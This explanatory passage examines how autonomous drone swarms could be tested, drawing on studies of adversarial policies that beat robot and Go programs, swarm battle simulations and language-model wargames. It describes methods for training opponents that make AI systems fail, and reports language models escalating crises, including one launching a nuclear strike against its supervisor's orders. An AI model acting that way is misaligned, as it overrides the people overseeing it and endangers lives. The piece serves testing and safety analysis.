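South's five-second pause would end an accidental exchange only if North's drones stopped firing when South's did. Before a clash, South's engineers would want to know whether North's drones would stop, and what North's response ratio is. They can test their own drones as often as they like, but they have no copy of North's software, and North may change it at any time. The US directive nevertheless calls for tests that give confidence in a weapon against enemies who adapt.

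### Why a good test record may not carry over

Suppose North's engineers fly 2,000 test patrols along the river. On some, the drones fly alone. On the rest, they meet target drones scripted to fly past, cross the river or turn back. North's drones never attack anything they should not, so the engineers approve the software.

In service, South decides what North's drones encounter. South's operators might notice that North's drones swerve away from anything that approaches them faster than 50 kilometres an hour. They could then use repeated fast approaches to force a patrol into an air corridor used by small civilian aircraft that North's software never learned to recognise. No scripted target did this in the tests, because nobody had thought of it. South's software could also discover this tactic by itself, if it learned from experience and its designers rewarded it for keeping North's drones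 away from the river.

North's engineers would change the swerve rule once they understood the problem. South's software would then adjust to the new rule, and the original tests would no longer show how either force behaves.

A captured drone gives some insight into the enemy's software, as one did after the Zaporizhzhia attack, but only into the version it carried when captured. An army could also keep a separate wartime version that its patrols never use.

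Reading the software cannot yet replace testing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with two missiles that looked identical, only one of which was banned by a treaty. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring their neutron radiation. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do, and methods for interpreting neural networks are not mature enough to provide conclusive evidence.

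Researchers who build competing drones already avoid scripted opponents. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training against fixed or scripted opponents typically produces brittle behaviour that fails against new tactics. Tang and colleagues trained one program to chase and another to escape, in 2,048 simulated arenas at once, and then flew both on real quadcopters. A program that trained only against the latest version of its opponent kept adjusting to that version and lost the ability to handle earlier ones, so they kept a pool of past opponents for training.

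The experiment shows that small drones can learn tactics, such as baiting and dodging, that no engineer wrote. A tester who knew only the original code could not have listed those tactics in advance. The drones were unarmed and flew in a small indoor arena, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often such software would fire by mistake.

### Opponents trained to cause failure

An adversarial policy is a way of acting trained to make a particular opposing AI system fail. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers that use such policies in contests between simulated robots, most of them humanoid. Their victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which a program improves by competing against versions of itself. Each attacker trained for only 20 million steps against a victim whose software stayed fixed. The attacker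 could observe the victim's actions but could not see inside its neural network.

In one contest, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner failed against the adversary because it could see the blocker's position, which it needed to see against an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid that position, the runner won 99% of its contests against the adversary, but it lost 78% of those against the ordinary blocker, a worse result than when it could see.

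Odd behaviour alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of the time. A team that tested only against those blockers would have concluded that the runner could cope with strange opponents.

The attack's success varied between victims and between games. In a sumo contest, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did badly in contests between four-legged robots with simpler bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent can vary more of what the victim observes. If that also holds for drones, a swarm would be difficult to test against, because the enemy can rearrange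 dozens of aircraft at once.

The researchers then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had originally, this time by tripping the runner. Retraining also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents preserved more of that skill, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of the time, about nine points more than before any retraining.

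### Superhuman Go programs

These simulated robots were clumsier than people, so their failures might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. When KataGo searches ahead before each move, it plays far better than any human.

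The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the patched program won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

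A second adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

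The adversary loses to human amateurs, so testers cannot assume that a system that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer. A drone that has to react within a second could not use that much computation.

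Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack by studying the game records, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the old adversary then almost never won. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

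Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the table, moderate search means 512 steps per move, and deep search means 65,536.

| Defence | Result against older attacks | Result against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The developers add known attack positions to KataGo's training | KataGo defends well against the original ring attack | One attack with a different trick wins 91% of games at moderate search. A larger ring wins 56% against a later version at deep search |
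| Nine rounds in which an attacker finds a weakness and KataGo learns to resist it | KataGo loses only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers | One new ring attack wins 81% at moderate search, and another wins 42% at deep search |
| A Go program with a different type of neural network | The program loses 2.5% of games to the original attack at moderate search | A retrained ring attack wins 78% at deep search |

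Newly trained attackers beat every defence, but the defences made attacks harder. The attack that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at moderate search won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

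An enemy would find it harder to attack a drone this way. The Go researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked and check how it would respond to any position. An army would first have to recover a working drone and copy its software, or build a close imitation. Wind and poor camera images might also spoil a trick that depended on exact movements. However, the attacks on other Go programs suggest that a weakness found in public software could also exist in a secret system built in a similar way. Many small drones use commercial computers and object-detection methods that an enemy can buy and study.

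Making an AI system robust is easier in Go than on a battlefield. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. If skilled developers worked for years and still left an exploitable weakness, a drone developer has little reason to assume that a few months of trials will find every weakness in a swarm.

The attackers in these experiments were trained to win. A state could use the same method for other purposes, such as training drones whose movements make an enemy swarm misidentify a bus as a launcher. A developer can also train attackers against its own drones before they enter service. Gleave and colleagues recommend adversarial policies as a way to uncover unexpected failures, even where no enemy is expected to use them.

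### Forty drones against forty

The contests described so far had two players, but Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated a battle between two swarms in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. Forty red drones fly towards a valuable target, and 40 blue drones take off from it to stop them. Every drone has the same speed, weapon range and rate of fire, and shoots at the nearest enemy. A drone's chance of being destroyed rises as an enemy gets closer.

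Blue drones head for the centre of the red swarm, while red drones steer away from any blue drone that comes too close. As the swarms meet, the red one spreads out and flows around the blue one, and the blue drones turn and chase it. In the researchers' example, red destroys all 40 blue drones and the target.

A single steering rule changed the result, and an enemy can keep that kind of detail secret. An officer who compared only numbers and weapons would have expected an even fight, and a government that used the same specifications to predict response ratios would have expected roughly one loss for each kill on both sides.

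Clark and colleagues then varied the numbers of drones and their weapons to see whether the outcome followed a pattern. It did. For each set of weapons there was an effective size of the attacking swarm, and the defenders needed about twice that many drones to win. Except where the defenders' range was short, the effective size was approximately

N × 5e^(−1.8r) × f^0.6

where N is the number of attackers, r is the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers' range, and f is the attackers' rate of fire divided by the defenders' rate.

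The researchers apply this to a planner who faces 50 attackers and can buy two types of drone. The first fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two-thirds of their range, while the second matches them in both respects. By the formula, the planner needs about 100 drones of the first type or 83 of the second, so the extra range helps more here than the faster fire. The second figure also means that 50 evading attackers can match a considerably larger force with identical weapons.

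In the simulations, defenders whose weapon range fell below a certain threshold became so ineffective that the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. A designer could easily miss this threshold, because each weapon's power faded smoothly with distance and nothing in its specification indicated a sudden limit. The researchers think the threshold probably depends on how far the attackers stay from the defenders. If so, the attackers could change it with a software update.

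Formulas of this kind can predict the result of a new combination of weapons and numbers without another simulation, as long as both sides keep the same rules. A change of rules may require a different formula. In another simulation, defenders had to catch attackers that scattered in all directions. With a standard method of assigning targets, eight times as many attackers required about four times as many defenders. When a program planned the best routes in advance, preliminary results suggested that twice as many defenders would be enough. An old forecast could therefore be badly wrong if an enemy improved its planning, even if it had the same number of drones.

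Clark and colleagues do not claim to have found universal laws, and they have not compared these results with real aircraft. Neither swarm learned during the battle, and both had orders to fight. The simulation therefore shows how hard it is to predict the result of a swarm battle from a description of the drones, but not how often two patrols would start a battle by mistake. Researchers could adapt the method to that question by giving both swarms peacetime rules, adding false alarms and counting how many exchanges died out.

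### Language models in simulated crises

Most studies that directly test whether AI systems escalate use large language models, the type of software behind chatbots. The models play the role of national leaders or their advisers.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, put five language models in charge of invented nations. According to Fujimoto and Benz, each model chose actions for its nation, ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model then described the consequences. All five initially escalated by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly and with little warning. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

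The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer ones, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders. In Rivera's study, a language model also made up the consequences of the other models' actions, so some of the escalation may have come from how it described them.

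This kind of result is hard to judge without knowing what people would do in the same situation. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted with changes to the scenario.

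The study closest to two forces reacting to each other is Payne's, from King's College London in February 2026, in which recent models led opposing states through a many-turn crisis. As Jensen and colleagues summarise the results, a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side give way. The models reduced their violence under pressure but never made concessions or withdrew. The long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them.

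Jensen and colleagues instead tested how stable such choices are. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

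In an escalation scenario, models had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

The same model often answered the same question differently. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model chooses a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular prompt, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance. Software tests are at least easy to repeat, whereas each of Lin-Greenberg's seven teams of officers played his scenario only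 once.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model vary its wording at random, and they changed the order of the options each time. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the escalation scenarios and chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

The country making the decision affected the models' answers more than the added pressure did. Across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when North Korea was deciding and about 10% when the United States was. The added sentences changed a model's rate by at most about eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear policies.

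The benchmark does not test behaviour against an opponent, because each scenario ends with the model's first choice. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model cannot negotiate, consult an ally or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, although most of the alternatives they gave resembled a listed option. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison.

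None of these models controlled a drone. A swarm's software works with positions, speeds and sensor readings, and usually chooses from a short list of actions such as firing, turning or following. It does not read a story about a country's survival and write a justification. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate a drone's response ratio or how often it would fire by mistake.

The studies are more relevant to the hour after a clash. In the river example, an officer who has just lost a drone might ask a language model whether to pull back, send more drones or strike the base. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have already built command software that assigns tasks to drones, and have formed partnerships with the companies that develop leading language models. A model advising the officer could raise the force's response ratio by recommending a harsher reply, even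 if the drones worked perfectly. An army would have to test the drones and the advice together, because a fault in either could escalate an exchange.

### What a sound test would include

A useful test starts with varied opponents. North's engineers could build some that follow simple rules, copy others from captured drones and train the rest by different methods. Some should be weak or behave badly, since a weak player beat KataGo. Others should drift, malfunction or carry civilian markings, because most of what a patrol meets in peacetime is not an enemy. Tang and colleagues chose past opponents to avoid spending training time on those that were far too easy or too strong. That makes sense for teaching a drone to fly well, but a safety test has to include those opponents too.

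The test also needs opponents that learn as it runs. A separate team would train them against a copy of North's software and reward them each time the software made an unintended engagement or retaliated beyond its limits. The team should have a large budget and no stake in the drone's approval. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulation, but finding none means little unless the team also reports how hard it tried. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy, and a drone's test report could state the same figure. They also ask whether a program makes losing mistakes that a human would not. The equivalent for a drone would be an attack that an ordinary soldier would recognise as wrong.

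Engineers should deliberately cause faults during these encounters. They might cut the radio link, shift the satellite-derived position by 200 metres, switch off a friendly drone's transponder or insert a false track into the sensor data. Tang and colleagues did a mild version of this in training, randomly varying engine thrust by 10% and response delays by up to 30%. Engineers also need to combine faults, because several occurred together when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. Ten faults form 45 pairs, so dividing 3,000 encounters equally among the single faults and the pairs would give each only about 55.

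A pass-or-fail result would leave out what happens after the first shot, so engineers should measure the response ratio by removing one of North's drones and counting how many opposing drones the rest destroy in reply. They would repeat this with different opponents, with an inaccurate count of losses and with jamming. Random variation makes a ratio close to 1 hard to distinguish from 1. If the true average were 0.9 and the replies varied as in the Poisson model, engineers would need about 350 removals to show with 95% confidence that the average was below 1.

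North could measure only its own ratio this way, because the test does not include South's real software. North can allow for this by choosing a ratio well below 1. Retaliation grows when the product of the two ratios exceeds 1, so South's ratio would have to rise above about 1.1 if North's were 0.9, but above 2 if North's were 0.5. However, this margin depends on an accurate measurement, and an opponent that evaded or attacked in a new way could change North's ratio too.

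A fixed rule in ordinary code is easier to check than learned behaviour. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early ended that kind of defeat, although it did not prevent the ring attack. If a drone's program limited it to ten attacks, engineers could show that the program would block an eleventh whatever the opponent did, but they could not show in the same way that the first ten would hit the right targets.

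Testing has to start again after every software update, including one that corrects a fault. After the runner learned to resist one adversary, it no longer played well against an ordinary blocker, and a tester who repeated only the failed test would have missed this loss. An update to the enemy's software can also make old results unreliable, so North would have to watch for changes in how South's drones fly and add the new behaviour to its tests.

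### How much a clean record proves

If North's drones complete 3,000 independent test encounters without an unintended engagement, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1% per encounter, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. At 1,000 encounters a day, that rate would mean an average of one unintended engagement every day.

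A shortcut gives nearly the same answer for any large test with no failures: divide three by the number of encounters.

| Test encounters without an unintended engagement | Highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | What that rate would mean at 1,000 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 | About 1 a month |
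| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 | About 1 a year |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits. But a government that wanted evidence of no more than one unintended engagement a year would need more than a million encounters without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 encounters would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If engineers then fixed the fault, they would have to restart the count because the software would have changed.

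A test team that flew 20 encounters a day would need five months to complete 3,000 and 150 years to complete 1.1 million. Large live trials are also expensive. Clark and colleagues mention an exercise in which US military academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against each other, and say that repeating it with many different numbers and types of drone would cost too much. Simulation is quicker. If each encounter lasted a minute, the 2,048 arenas that Tang and colleagues ran in parallel would complete 1.1 million in about nine hours. The team would then need flight tests to check whether the simulated drones, sensors and faults behaved like real ones.

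Even a million simulated encounters could give false confidence if they involved the same few opponents. Suppose North's 3,000 encounters consisted of 100 against each of 30 opponents. North would learn a lot about those 30 and much less about the next one. If none of the 30 caused a failure, and North had picked them at random from all the opponents South might use, nearly 10% of those possible opponents could still cause one.

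South would look for an opponent that worked, as the Go researchers did, rather than pick one at random. When the patched version of KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first adversary, the shortcut would have put its highest plausible rate of defeat at 0.3%. That estimate was fair for games against the same adversary, but the next adversary won every game it played against the patched program when the program played without search.
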